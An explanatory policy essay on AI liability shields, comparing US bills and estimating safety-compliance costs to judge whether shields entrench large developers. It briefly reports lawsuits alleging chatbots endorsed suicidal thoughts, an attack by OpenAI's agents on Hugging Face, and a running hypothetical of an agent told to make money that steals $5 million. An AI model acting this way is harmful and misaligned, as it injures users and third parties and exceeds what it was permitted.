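# Do Liability Shields Tied to Costly Safety Processes Entrench the Largest AI Developers?

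## What a liability shield is and what counts as a barrier to entry

A liability shield is a legal rule that protects a company from some or all lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. Lawyers often call it a safe harbor. Bills in Illinois and in Congress, among others, would offer one to AI developers, usually on the condition that they take a safety measure such as publishing a safety protocol, testing their models for dangerous abilities before release, or passing an outside audit.

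Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and costly AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Laws often define the group by computing power or training cost. Supporters of shields say they produce safety work that the threat of lawsuits alone would not. Some critics say that only the largest developers can afford the conditions, so the shield protects them from competitors as well as from plaintiffs. Other critics say the conditions require so little that the public gives up its right to sue and gets nothing in return. It is hard to make both criticisms of the same bill, because conditions that are cheap to meet exclude few companies unless the bill admits only large ones in the first place.

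### How an injured person sues an AI developer today

In the United States, people harmed by an AI system sue mainly under tort law, which lets victims of careless or dangerous conduct claim compensation. State judges made most of this law case by case, and it applies to AI without a dedicated statute. It requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Frontier developers therefore already have considerable exposure to liability, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

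The ordinary claim is negligence, which requires the plaintiff to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her actual harm. Courts tend to ask narrow questions about care. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip justified the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts in AI cases to ask whether the company used well-established safety practices, but probably not whether it should have built such a system at all.

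Courts rely heavily on industry standards to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Ignoring precautions that competitors take is strong evidence of negligence, and breaching a safety statute can be close to conclusive. Compliance is weaker evidence in the developer's favor. Unless a legislature has said otherwise, courts treat obeying the regulations as necessary but not sufficient, so a developer with a perfect compliance record can still lose. A liability shield changes this rule by making compliance a protection against liability, rather than only evidence of reasonable care.

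Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every precaution. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they are slow to add to the list. Another form of strict liability covers defective products, though in many states product law mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones. Whether a chatbot is a product is disputed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, a law firm's note on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, explains a May 2025 ruling by a federal court in Florida in a suit over a 14-year-old's suicide. The court held that a chatbot app counts as a product where the alleged defect lies in its design, but not where it lies in ideas or expressions within the app. The parties settled before the court reached the merits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable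 For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI, which is defending three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, argues that ChatGPT is not a product.

Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI played a part, let alone whose. Courts also generally refuse damages for injuries the defendant could not have foreseen, and a criminal's misuse of a product raises that problem. In another of the Florida State suits, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The victim's own fault can also prevent recovery. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, counts four states and the District of Columbia where a plaintiff who is even one percent at fault recovers nothing, and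 33 states that bar recovery once the plaintiff's share reaches 50 or 51 percent. A user who gave an AI agent access to her payment details could easily run into those limits.

A shield would remove real legal exposure, but nobody knows how much. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases that accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen more suits against the company over two days that October, eight of them from state attorneys general. At the start of December the San Francisco families still did not know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. The states mainly accuse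 OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, so a shield that covered only personal-injury and property claims would probably not block their suits.

### Four forms of protection

Shields differ in how much of a lawsuit they stop, which is easiest to see by applying them to the same case. Suppose a user tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to make money, and it breaks into an unrelated building firm's bank account and takes $5 million. (Weil discusses a very similar case, as do van der Merwe and colleagues.) The developer had met every safety condition in the statute, but its managers had released the agent even though the company's testers had warned them that it stole in simulations. With no shield, a jury would weigh that warning against the developer's audit certificate and decide whether the developer is liable.

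Immunity is the strongest form of shield. The developer asks the judge to dismiss the case at the outset, before the firm's lawyers can demand internal documents. If the judge agrees, the firm collects nothing, and the testers' warning may never come out. The best-known American example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from suits over what their users post. It works as an immunity, and companies typically raise it in a motion to dismiss, as Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) notes. Section 230 requires little of platforms in return. An immunity with safety conditions is harder to apply, because the firm can dispute that the developer met them, and someone then has to settle the facts. A statute can avoid that dispute by making a certificate conclusive proof of compliance, and the protection then depends almost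 entirely on whoever issues the certificates.

An affirmative defense is a reason for winning that the defendant has to prove. The building firm's case goes ahead, and its lawyers can look for signs that the auditor missed something or that the developer departed from its own protocol. If the developer proves that it met the conditions, it wins despite the ignored warning, unless the conditions cover that warning. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that Haykel describes, proposed this defense for developers that passed a private body's audit.

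Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured party proves otherwise. The firm produces the testers' warning, and if that persuades the jury, it recovers the full $5 million. This may add less than it seems to, since a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The gain to the developer depends on how much proof the statute demands to overcome the presumption. It also does nothing against a strict liability claim, where care is not the issue. (Legislatures can point a presumption the other way too. Haykel suggests presuming the developer liable when its agent departed from industry best practice.)

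Under a damages cap, a victim still has to prove negligence, but the statute limits how much she can collect. If the cap is $1 million, she collects $1 million even if her losses were larger. For a case of this size, the cap is in one respect the mildest of the four, since the victim can still go to court and recover some money. In a disaster, though, a cap can protect the developer more than a presumption would, because victims who overcome a presumption could still win a $5 billion judgment.

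Any of these can also be narrow or broad. The federal RISE Act would cover only errors that AI products make when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. Another of Haykel's options would block claims by customers, who chose to use the product, but leave the developer liable to bystanders, so the building firm could sue as if no shield existed.

### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

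The charge that a shield entrenches the largest developers is a claim about barriers to entry, and economists disagree about what those are. Joe Bain (1956) defined a barrier as any advantage over potential entrants that lets incumbents (companies already established in a market) keep prices above competitive levels without attracting new firms. George Stigler (1968) defined it more narrowly, as a cost that entrants must bear and incumbents do not. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) quotes both definitions and shows that American courts have used one or the other. In 1984 a federal appeals court followed Bain and treated large capital requirements as a barrier. Two years later another used Stigler's test and found no barriers in the insurance industry.

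A compliance rule that applies to every company can be a barrier to entry under one definition but not the other. Suppose that meeting a safety condition costs $20 million a year however much a company sells, and that every company in the market keeps 15 cents of each dollar of sales before paying that cost. An incumbent with $2 billion in sales earns $300 million, pays the $20 million and keeps $280 million. An entrant that expects $100 million in sales would earn $15 million, pay $20 million and lose $5 million, so it stays away. The rule is a barrier in Bain's sense because the incumbent keeps earning high profits and no rival enters, but it is not a barrier in Stigler's sense because both companies face the same $20 million cost.

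Stigler's defenders can fairly reply that the entrant's problem is its size and that nothing stops it from growing. With these numbers, it breaks even at about $133 million in sales. McAfee and Mialon accept part of this. They argue that economies of scale deter entry only where customers find it costly to switch suppliers, and that in the long run scale is not a barrier in Stigler's sense. But they also propose an "antitrust" barrier, which is any cost that delays entry and leaves the public worse off than if the same entry had happened immediately. A cost that incumbents also paid can still be an antitrust barrier.

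Whether the delay matters in practice depends on how long it lasts. *Barriers to Entry* (Carlton, 2005) argues that it is more useful to ask how fast new firms erode high profits, since the long run may be too far off to be of practical interest. It also repeats an example of Stigler's that shows how odd the narrow definition can get. If a government allows only 100 firms in an industry and sells the 100 licences on an open market, there is no barrier by Stigler's test, although the 101st firm cannot get in. Bain's definition, combined with attention to delay, is a better guide for judging an AI bill, because an entrant that arrives two years late in this industry has missed several generations of models.

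Shields are usually voluntary, which complicates the arithmetic above. An entrant that cannot afford the safety conditions can skip them, save the $20 million, and face the same lawsuits it faced before the bill passed. It can still lose ground, because its shielded rivals now have lower legal risk and large customers may insist on a certified supplier. Its position in court may also get worse. Once most of the industry follows the conditions, a plaintiff can present them as the industry standard and use the entrant's failure to meet them as evidence of negligence.

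### Three claims that the debate runs together

People arguing about shields shift between claiming that a shield makes models safer, that it keeps rivals out, and that it changes how fast developers race to release stronger models. Almost any combination of these claims can be true. A demanding and expensive condition might make models safer and also keep small companies out, so evidence of a safety gain does not address concerns about competition.

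A shield makes models safer only if its conditions get developers to do something useful that they would not have done anyway, and if that gain outweighs the caution they drop once lawsuits threaten them less. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about the lost caution, arguing that conditional shields weaken the incentive to go beyond the rules and could freeze safety practices while the understanding of AI safety is still developing. The loss is large if developers now fund safety work mainly because they fear jury verdicts. It is small if lawsuits deter them little today, either because victims can rarely prove causation or because the harm would be so large that the developer is judgment-proof (it has too few assets to pay the damages).

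A liability shield keeps rivals out only if there are companies that would otherwise enter, its conditions are too costly for them, and going without it would hurt them enough to change their plans. A start-up that cannot raise the money to train a frontier model could not compete with OpenAI anyway, so a $20 million audit programme would not be the reason it stayed out. The same programme could keep out a small company that adapts an existing model for hospitals, if the bill covers such companies.

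A shield changes the race between developers only if it changes what a developer gains or loses by releasing a model sooner. The direction of the effect is uncertain, because lower expected damages encourage earlier releases, while a condition that requires months of testing first delays them. Fewer competitors might ease the pressure to release early, or might leave a few rich companies racing just as hard. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that one company's careless practices can weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. Conditions that every developer met would counter that, but a developer far behind the leaders may value speed more than the shield.

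## What each proposal gives and what it asks in return

Titles are a poor guide to these bills. In the spring of 2026, Illinois lawmakers had both an Artificial Intelligence Safety Act and an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act before them. The first would have protected developers from lawsuits over disasters. The second, now law, makes the largest developers hire auditors and protects nobody from lawsuits. It helps to put the same seven questions to any such text:

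- Who is eligible? A threshold in computing power or money can shut out a small company before it gets as far as the cost of complying.
- Which harms does the shield cover? It may be every injury, only catastrophes, or only misuse by customers.
- How strong is the protection? It may be an immunity, an affirmative defense, a presumption or a cap.
- What must the developer do? Publishing a document is much easier than passing a test.
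- Who checks that the developer did it?
- How does a developer lose the shield?
- Who bears the loss when the shield holds? It falls on the victim, on an insurer, or on some other company that the victim can still sue.

### Illinois SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. Only a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model can use the bill's liability shield. A model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for hospitals probably can't use the shield.

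The shield covers only "critical harms," which means at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The building firm that lost $5 million to a thieving agent, in the earlier example, could sue exactly as it can today. The cut-off produces strange results at the margin. If a carelessly released model kills 99 people and injures no one else, their families can sue for negligence, and if it kills 100 they cannot. (Presumably the idea is that only claims this large could sink a big developer.)

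For harms of that size, a developer that meets the conditions would be liable only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, so victims would have no claim for ordinary carelessness or under strict liability. The bill does not specify who must prove that the developer met the conditions, or at what stage of the case, so judges would have to decide whether the shield is an immunity or an affirmative defense. Their decision could determine whether victims' lawyers can search the developer's files for evidence of recklessness. The bill would change only Illinois law, so people hurt in other states could normally still sue under their own states' laws.

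In return, the developer publishes two documents. The first is a safety and security protocol that summarizes seven topics at a high level, such as how the developer tests for critical harms, what risk thresholds it uses and how it secures unreleased models. The developer picks the thresholds and only has to give examples of what it might do if a model reaches one. It must explain "whether and how" it uses outside assessors, so a developer that uses none can say so and still qualify. The second is a transparency report, published with the model, that summarizes the results of the developer's own assessments and its response to them. The developer may redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information, and it does not have to justify the redactions or show anyone the full version.

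The developer must also have followed its protocol, but only up to the release. The protocol has to describe how the developer will monitor the model afterwards, but a developer that stops monitoring a week after launch keeps its shield unless stopping was reckless. No agency reviews any of this, so the first outsider to check would probably be a judge, after a disaster.

A developer that has written a similar protocol can also qualify by a shortcut. It can either agree to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, or sign an agreement that lets a US federal agency test its frontier models and release information about the agency's evaluations of the public ones. Signing that agreement is enough, even if the agency has not run a test, and the model does not have to pass one.

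Another shortcut covers developers that comply with a substantially similar law in another state. California's SB 53 already makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it. If Illinois judges found the two laws similar enough, those companies would get the shield for work that California already requires. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A newcomer below that threshold would have to write its protocol just for Illinois.

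The clause that most clearly favors established companies is a waiver. A developer can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference, in capabilities or in risks of critical harm, between its new model and a frontier model that it has already evaluated in a similar way. A company with one evaluated model behind it can therefore release an updated version and keep the shield without publishing anything. A company training its first frontier model has no earlier evaluation to point to and must meet the conditions in full. (The clause does not require the earlier model to be the developer's own, so a newcomer might try evaluating a rival's downloadable model first. It is hard to guess whether a court would accept that.)

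The advantage is small as long as the waiver only spares the developer two documents, but it would matter much more if a legislature copied the clause into a bill with expensive conditions. The waiver is limited because the developer must compare each new model with one it actually evaluated, so it cannot keep releasing slightly stronger models and comparing each one only with the last.

When the shield protects the developer, the loss falls on the victims and their insurers, or on whoever else they can sue. That could be a smaller company whose product ran on the model, since a company that never trained a frontier model has no shield.

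SB 3444 stalled in May 2026. The bill's official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), lists four successive committee deadlines and no committee vote. It shows no action since May 22, when the Senate returned the bill to its Assignments committee. Even if SB 3444 passed, it would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers.

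### Dean Ball's certification plan

Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored California's SB 813, proposed a more demanding trade in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize several private bodies to certify frontier developers, which could choose whether to join. The certifying body would check that a developer meets a heightened standard of care, and in exchange victims could not sue the developer in tort over a customer's misuse of its models.

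Claims under consumer protection and civil rights laws would go ahead. The plan might not block the building firm's claim either. The user only told the agent to make money, and the agent chose to steal. Customer misuse fits a criminal who asks a model for malware much better than it fits an agent that breaks the law unprompted. The plan also leaves out self-driving cars, robots and drones, which Ball thinks existing law handles reasonably well.

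Ball would define who is covered by company rather than by model. He objects to thresholds like 10^26 operations because the frontier moves, so a threshold set today would eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. That is a good argument against a fixed threshold in a mandate, but in a voluntary shield, a fixed threshold such as the one in SB 3444 would make more companies eligible for protection as computing gets cheaper.

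The private bodies would write the technical standards and compete on cost and method, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Ball thinks a system like this should encourage developers, for example, to check training data for security holes, monitor for illicit requests, make models resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards, and give models to the government for testing before release. He concedes that some of these measures are often impossible for open-weight developers, who publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. They usually cannot see what users do with it, and users can remove the safeguards. A certifier that insisted on such measures would shut out open-weight developers whatever their budget.

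Ball also expects the leading firms' practices to become a benchmark for everyone else. This may be good for safety, but a start-up that stays out could be worse off in court.

### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in June 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill has no size threshold. It defines a developer as anyone who creates or modifies an AI product, controls its design, or sells it under their own name, so both a five-person start-up and Google are eligible.

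The developer gets immunity for errors its product makes while a licensed professional is using it to serve a client. Because the immunity depends on how the professional was using the product, not on who is suing, it would seem to block suits by injured bystanders as well as by clients. It would override state law, except for claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation and claims that arise outside professional use. It does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

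The conditions require much more disclosure than those in SB 3444. Before release, the developer must publish a model card describing the training data, the testing, the product's limitations and the steps taken against errors. It must also publish the model specification, the text that steers the product's behavior. That includes the hidden instructions the model receives before a conversation, any guiding document used in training, and the rubrics given to the people who rate its answers. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals plainly where the product fails.

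The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers," so these documents may cost more to produce than they appear to. If the largest developers publish long cards after months of testing, a start-up might have to match them, depending on whom a court regards as its peers. A company that builds on someone else's closed model may not know the training data sources that its card has to describe.

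No agency checks the documents, so a court would have to do it in a lawsuit. The developer has 30 days to update them after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for harm that the missing update causes after that date. Even when the developer is immune, a client can still sue a careless professional. But a patient whose doctor reasonably relied on a faulty product would probably bear the loss herself.

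### California SB 813, from immunity to a rule of evidence

SB 813 began as something close to Ball's plan, but with a much broader shield. Under the March 2025 text, the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its certification would be an affirmative defense to any resulting claim except one for intentional misconduct. The bill had no size threshold.

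*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's hearing that April, strongly criticized the defense as "near total immunity" and pointed out that it protected the companies and people using the product as well as its developer. In its example, a company runs a fleet of self-driving vehicles on certified software, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the software's developer.

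The checks on the certifiers were weak too. Each one would audit its own independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could not change a certifier's plan and had to designate at least one certifier. Revoking a certificate would not have helped people already hurt, because the defense depended on whether the product was certified at the time of the injury. Consumer groups complained that a developer would keep its protection even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate.

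The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only. An injured person could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. That standard is easy to meet, and the testers' warning in the building firm's case would probably meet it. The committee then approved the bill 10 to 0.

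The presumption was gone by January 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which covers the bill as amended on January 5, lists no protection from lawsuits among the bill's provisions. A cost estimate in the same document still mentions the presumption, apparently left over from the earlier version. The trade group TechNet, which opposed the bill throughout, complained that it lacked clear incentives. TechNet was right about that, because the shield had been the main reason for a developer to sign up. By July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the bill would have set up a state commission to write voluntary standards. Lawmakers dropped the commission before the final vote.

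Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire these organizations, which may charge the companies they assess as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

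The law does not make anyone liable solely for failing to comply with one of its standards. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

So no shield survived, and a developer gets only an assurance that the court will treat its audit as relevant evidence, which most courts would probably have done anyway. Even this could hurt the developer, because the plaintiff's lawyers will want to know what the auditor found. A company that skips the audit also gets some protection, which matters for small developers. A plaintiff cannot win merely by showing that the company ignored the standard, although she may be able to use that as one piece of evidence that it was careless.

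### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, within a week of SB 3444's return to the Assignments committee, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028 they must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the act's requirements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it must explain the redactions.

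Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The act creates no private right to sue, so a member of the public cannot go to court over a missed audit alone. This does not shield developers from other claims, because Section 30 preserves every existing right and remedy. Someone injured by a model can bring the same negligence claim as before and could probably cite a missed audit as evidence. In a note, Davis Wright Tremaine calls another part of the act a "safe harbor," but that part only lets a developer satisfy the act by following an equivalent federal standard.

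SB 315 therefore requires much more than SB 3444 and gives nothing in return, and its heaviest costs fall on the biggest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it. A start-up below the revenue threshold has to publish basic information about a new frontier model and report serious incidents, but it does not need an auditor to be on equal terms with its larger rivals in court.

### The federal drafts of 2026

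The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, contains no liability shield for developers. Its requirements increase with a developer's size. A large frontier developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must have an annual compliance audit. A very large one, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire a federally licensed verification organization that reports at least every six months. The bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, but it would not displace generally applicable laws. Those should include ordinary negligence law, so victims could still sue.

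The bill does contain a very strong shield for the verification organizations. If a model that one of them assessed causes a catastrophe, a victim can sue the organization only for death or serious physical injury, not for property loss alone. She must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the organization's willful misconduct was the cause. An organization that followed its obligations and the government's guidance has, by definition, not committed willful misconduct. The discussion draft that preceded the bill already had a similar shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The shield doesn't favor one developer over another, but if a disaster bankrupts the developer, victims will seldom be able to recover damages from the organization that checked its safeguards. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

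In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes evaluators who certify themselves, a requirement that the Commerce Department get a court order to block a dangerous model, and a bar on state frontier-AI laws. None of these shields developers from claims for damages, though the article may omit a clause, and only the draft's own wording could settle the matter. The closest provision would keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would protect a developer from an order to withdraw its product but not from a claim for compensation. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

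Unlike a liability shield, Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The building firm, which never used the agent that robbed it, looks like the kind of plaintiff the bill is meant for.

### The proposals side by side

Four of the texts would shield developers:

| | Illinois SB 3444 | Ball's plan | RISE Act | California SB 813, March 2025 text |
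|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Companies that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations or $100 million of computing | Frontier developers that opt in | Any developer | Any developer, and anyone using the product |
| Harms covered | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Misuse by customers | Errors while a licensed professional serves a client | Personal injury and property damage |
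| Strength | No liability unless intentional or reckless | No tort liability for covered harms | Immunity unless reckless or willful | Affirmative defense unless intentional |
| What the developer must do | Publish a protocol and a report, or use a shortcut | Meet a private body's standard of care | Publish a model card, a specification and guidance for professionals | Get a certificate of heightened care |
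| Who checks | A court, after the harm | A private body under government oversight | A court, after the harm | A private body that the attorney general designates |
| How the shield is lost | Recklessness, a missing document, or breaking the protocol before release | Leaving the scheme or losing the certificate | Recklessness, missing documents, or a late update that causes harm | Losing the certificate before the injury |
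| Who bears the loss | Victims, or other companies they can sue | Victims, unless the person who misused the model can pay | The client, or a careless professional | Victims |
| The building firm's $5 million claim | Unaffected | Unclear | Unaffected | Blocked |
| Status | Back in the Assignments committee, May 2026 | Academic proposal, 2025 | Introduced June 2025 | Replaced; the 2026 law has no shield |

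The other five would not, as far as the evidence goes:

| | What it would do | Effect on a victim's lawsuit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, as enacted | Sets up voluntary verification | An audit counts as relevant evidence | Signed September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual outside audits of large developers | None | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires audits and licensed verification, by size | Claims against developers survive; claims against verifiers nearly vanish | Pending in the House |
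| Anthropic's leaked draft | Requires outside evaluation by self-certified evaluators | No developer shield reported | Draft, under revision |
| CLAIM Act | Clarifies liability for harm by AI agents | Makes suing easier | Draft, October 2026 |

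## How to work out what a shield costs and is worth to each developer

All four shields compared above are optional, so their effect on competition depends on which developers would accept them. A developer gains if the lawsuits it avoids would have cost more than the extra safety work. The cost of that work changes fairly little with a company's size, but the cost of lawsuits depends heavily on how much the company has to lose. Published figures allow a rough estimate of what the work costs. Nobody can say with much confidence what the protection is worth, but simple arithmetic shows who would value it most.

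### What the safety work costs

Automated tests are the cheapest part of the safety process. Many of them are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running a frontier model once through SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, costs several hundred dollars. SWE-bench Multimodal, where each task takes longer, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of about $800 in usage fees for running one agent through eight benchmarks. Developers repeat these runs many times, but even fifty runs at $2,200 each would cost only $110,000.

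Companies that build products on someone else's model have a different bill, because they keep testing for as long as the product runs. According to *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), evaluation can easily take 10 to 15 percent of what an organization spends on running models. That would be $200,000 to $300,000 a year for a start-up that spends $2 million. (The paper takes the range from another source, so it is a rule of thumb at best.)

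Staff cost much more than benchmarks. A demanding shield would probably require tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and specialists have to design those tests and interpret the results. The most detailed breakdown is a few years old. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what the strictest draft of the EU's AI Act would cost the developer of a general-purpose model, for models of different sizes:

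| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by the developer's own staff | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Tests by outsiders | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of total investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The larger model takes a hundred times as much computing, but complying costs only 72 percent more because much of the cost is fixed. This is the main reason to expect demanding conditions to burden small developers more.

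The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, described these costs as negligible and used them to argue for stricter rules. But its percentages understate the burden on smaller developers, because it assumed that every developer spends €41.4 million a year on staff, a figure it derived from OpenAI's 2022 payroll. For a start-up that spent €10 million in total on its model, compliance would cost about 8 percent of that amount.

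More recent evidence suggests that the estimate for outside testing is too low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of model usage, excluding salaries, which OpenAI provided free. A routine audit should need less usage than this inquiry into a serious incident. Still, a developer that runs its own models can supply the usage for less than the list price, which a start-up that rents its model from OpenAI cannot do.

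Full outside audits go further than testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines them as rigorous checks of a developer's systems, practices and safety claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Few organizations do these audits yet, so there is no settled price. NTIA's *Required Evaluations*, a document from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites an estimate by the US Chamber of Commerce that audits cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars." The Chamber represents the businesses that would pay for them. The agency also cites a group that calls the cost modest next to the cost of developing a model, which can be true even if the Chamber's estimate is right.

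The budget of the audit institute AVERI gives some idea of what the specialists cost. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI wants $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year including overheads. Its founder, Miles Brundage, expects accounting firms, testing firms or start-ups to enter the business. California is trying to help this market grow, which should eventually lower prices. Besides SB 813, the governor signed a measure that sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

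A developer that hires five specialists at AVERI's rate ($2.3 million), buys an outside audit ($500,000), and spends $400,000 on model usage and another $400,000 on documentation and quality management would pay $3.6 million. A demanding shield like the one Ball proposes would therefore cost roughly $4 million a year. SB 3444 would cost far less to comply with because it requires little more than two documents. Ball also points out that a certifying body could pass safety research between developers, who may not be able to share it directly without breaking antitrust law. That might lower costs for smaller members, who could then use methods they hadn't paid to develop.

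### What the EU AI Act has cost so far

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) concluded that there were no reliable calculations of what it costs to comply with the EU's AI Act, which ought to be the best source of real figures but was mostly not yet in force. It repeated an older estimate of about €10,000 for a company that provides a high-risk system (one used in a sensitive area such as hiring), plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases.

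Start-ups expected to pay far more. In an early survey of over 100 of them, described in Whittaker's *EU AI Act* for the law firm Burges Salmon, about half expected costs of €160,000 to €330,000, and 19 percent expected more. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) reports a much-repeated estimate of up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost. The gap probably exists because the €10,000 figure is for companies that already follow standard business procedures, while a start-up without a quality management system would have to build one, which the Commission originally estimated would cost roughly €330,000.

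If that explanation is right, the cost of meeting a safety condition depends on what the developer was doing anyway. A shield modelled on the current practice of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost those two companies very little, while a newcomer would pay the full cost of compliance. This might not be a barrier to entry under Stigler's narrow definition, since the established companies paid for the same practices earlier.

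Vague rules also cost more than clear ones. The Commission surveyed 44 companies that had volunteered to comply early, and a fifth of respondents expected their costs to be at least 80 percent higher without agreed technical standards. It noted that the problem is worse for small companies with few lawyers. Audit budgets also leave out the cost of delay. ACT \| The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, a survey by an industry lobby, puts the cost of delays from regulation at $109,000 to $375,000 a year for the average small technology firm in the EU and UK. The group opposes such rules, and firms were estimating their own losses, so the range is more likely too high than too low.

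### Compliance next to the cost of training

$4 million is a small sum for a company at the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites estimates that training cost $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. It also cites a 2024 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that frontier models would soon cost about $1 billion to train, and the next generation more like $10 billion. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, companies training above 10^26 operations spend a smaller amount, hundreds of millions of dollars.

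The percentages depend on which costs are counted. The $41 million figure for GPT-4 covers only the training run. The Future Society's figure for the same model is €457 million because it includes buying the chips, other hardware and a year's salaries. A $4 million compliance bill is about 10 percent of GPT-4's training run but less than 1 percent of that broader total. It would be 0.4 percent of a $1 billion training run.

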